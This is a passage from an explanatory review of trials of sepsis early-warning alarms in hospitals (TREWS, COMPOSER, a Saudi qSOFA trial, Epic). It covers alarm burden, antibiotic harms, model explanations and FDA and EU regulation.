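|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 120 deaths among 6,000 (2.0%) | 68 deaths among 4,000 (1.7%) |
| During the pandemic | 160 deaths among 4,000 (4.0%) | 204 deaths among 6,000 (3.4%) |
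| Total | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) | 272 of 10,000 (2.7%) |

Adjusting for the period is therefore correct, and Arabi and colleagues had planned it before the trial. But the result depends on accurately modelling how risk changed over time, which is difficult when a pandemic arrives in waves and wards turn into intensive-care units. The result is still stronger evidence than the TREWS and COMPOSER studies provide, because the time at which each ward switched was assigned at random. Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as moderate.

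The Saudi trial weakens the case that sepsis alerts need a sophisticated model. qSOFA misses most septic patients in some settings, yet an alert based on it may have saved about one life for every 206 patients screened. The benefit may come largely from a nurse going to the bedside, whatever prompted the visit. None of the trials described here compared a machine-learning alarm with a qSOFA alert, so they can't show whether a more accurate model would save more lives. The InSight trial came closest, because its control group had a rule-based detector. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) reviewed randomised trials of sepsis alerts, but its search ended in June 2024, six months before the Saudi trial was published.

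### Alarms, antibiotics and harm

The number of alarms varies widely between systems. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about one for every 15. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, leaving about three rejected or unconfirmed for every two confirmed. This ratio is not directly comparable with the much worse one Tuttle and colleagues found for Epic's revised model, because a TREWS alert counted as correct if the clinicians who received it confirmed sepsis. TREWS could also be expected to be more precise because it waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting.

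That delay was deliberate. Clinicians had told the developers they wanted to see symptoms they could verify, and Henry and colleagues think the delay helped staff trust the system. But it also shortens the early warning that prediction is meant to provide. A correct warning six hours ahead may still get no response, because the doctor who examines the patient finds nothing wrong.

COMPOSER produced 235 alarms a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses closed 5.9% of them without giving an answer. In the Saudi trial, about 15% of patients on wards with visible alerts triggered at least one, and nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of those patients. At one American health system, staff acknowledged 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary. Acknowledging an alert takes one click and does not show that anyone examined the patient, but the 13% rate suggests that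 most of the alerts could not have helped.

Unnecessary antibiotics are the main medical risk of a false alarm. Few studies measured them in patients without sepsis, who receive most of the false alarms. Boussina and colleagues did not examine these patients at all in the COMPOSER study and list this as a limitation. The studies that did report antibiotic use disagree:

- In the Saudi trial, 80.8% of patients who triggered a visible alert started new antibiotics on the ward, compared with 72.2% of those whose alert stayed hidden. Days without antibiotics were almost the same across all patients, 83.8 and 83.9 out of 90.
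- In the InSight trial, 46% of patients with the alarm and 52% of those without it got antibiotics. The groups are too small to show whether the alarm changed this.
- In the Epic preprint, 43.5% of patients got antibiotics, fewer than the expected 47.0%. The doubts about its mortality result apply here as well.
- In the trial of reminder pages, doctors stopped antibiotics early in 35.1% of patients with pages and 33.4% of the others, which gives no clear sign that the pages led to more needless treatment.

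The Saudi trial also found possible harms. Infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were more common with visible alerts (adjusted odds ratio 1.30, interval 1.03 to 1.65), and more patients started dialysis or other kidney replacement therapy (1.20, interval 1.11 to 1.31). New drug-resistant bacteria were less common (0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.99), although heavier antibiotic use would be expected to make them more common. All these results depend on the same adjustment for time as the mortality result, so a reader who accepts the lower mortality has little reason to dismiss the possible harms.

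### What the alarms explained

The systems in these studies gave staff different amounts of explanation. Shimabukuro and colleagues describe a phone call with no treatment advice and do not mention any reasons given for the alarm. The qSOFA alert needs no added explanation because a nurse can directly check the signs it uses, which are breathing, blood pressure and mental state. COMPOSER's alert listed the main factors behind the model's prediction. The Spanish research institute IdISBa says doctors can interpret the warning from its own system, BIAlert Sepsis, before they decide on tests or treatment. It also reports 4% fewer intensive-care admissions, but this figure comes from a developer's announcement and does not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the alarm.

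TREWS listed the measurements it had used, with their values, and starred the most important ones. It chose these by replacing one value at a time with the population average and measuring how much the predicted risk changed. When two measurements carry much of the same information, this method can leave both without a star, like the removal method in the earlier example of creatinine and urea.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at one hospital. The stars appear to have mattered little to them. Clinicians had little time to look at the stars and did not think that understanding the model's reasoning for a particular patient would change their decisions. Some wrongly believed that TREWS checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the hospital's older alert had done. Clinicians trusted TREWS because they had seen it work, colleagues recommended it,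 and they knew of studies that had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the validation patients resembled "the patients that I'm treating".

These opinions come from 20 people who had already adopted TREWS, and some of the researchers had helped develop the system. Clinicians who had stopped using it might have complained about the lack of explanations. Still, the interviews are consistent with the experiments on written and simulated cases, in which explanations had little effect on doctors' choices.

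None of these trials tested the explanation separately from the alarm. Every nurse who got a COMPOSER alert also got the reasons for it, so we can't tell whether the reasons contributed to any benefit. A hospital could test this by showing all staff the same alarms and randomising only whether the reasons appear. Such a trial could measure time to antibiotics and the share of false alarms that staff correctly dismiss, which would require far fewer patients than measuring deaths.

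### What regulators have authorised and what they require

Few sepsis models have gone through formal review as medical devices. Raszke and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,000 devices with artificial intelligence in April 2025, none specifically for intensive care.

The list does include the Sepsis ImmunoScore, a product for emergency departments and wards that the FDA authorised in April 2024. Made by Prenosis, it combines vital signs with blood tests to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. The supporting evidence covers its accuracy, with an AUROC of about 0.8 at hospitals that supplied no training data, but not its effect on survival. It is for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection and have ordered a blood culture, so it helps to sort suspected cases but cannot alert staff to an infection they haven't suspected.

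In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support programs from the definition of a medical device if a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, sepsis alarms don't qualify for this exemption even if they list Shapley values, because the FDA considers that a clinician in an emergency has no time for such a review. The interviews about TREWS support this view. The Epic preprint says that its results support the model's safety and effectiveness under the principles for medical software, but this is the researchers' judgement, not an authorisation.

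In Europe, independent certification bodies assess most medical software of this kind before a company can sell it. Persson, Östling and colleagues wrote in *A Machine Learning Sepsis Prediction Algorithm for Intended Intensive Care Unit Use* (2021) that no prospectively validated machine-learning model for sepsis was then available for clinical use in Europe. They developed NAVOY Sepsis, a neural network trained on MIMIC-III, to fill that gap.

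*Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients using a machine learning algorithm* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022) describes a trial in Malmö of what appears to be the same model. The trial randomised 305 patients to visible or hidden alerts, and the model made predictions for both groups. The main aim was to test the model's accuracy, and the hidden-alert group allowed this without the alerts influencing care. The trial was too small to detect a realistic effect on deaths.

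The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats medical software that needs outside certification as high-risk. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe an explanation method, such as feature attribution, or set a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A sepsis alarm could therefore come with a readable list of reasons that misdescribes how the model reached its prediction, unless the developer or certifier chooses to check.
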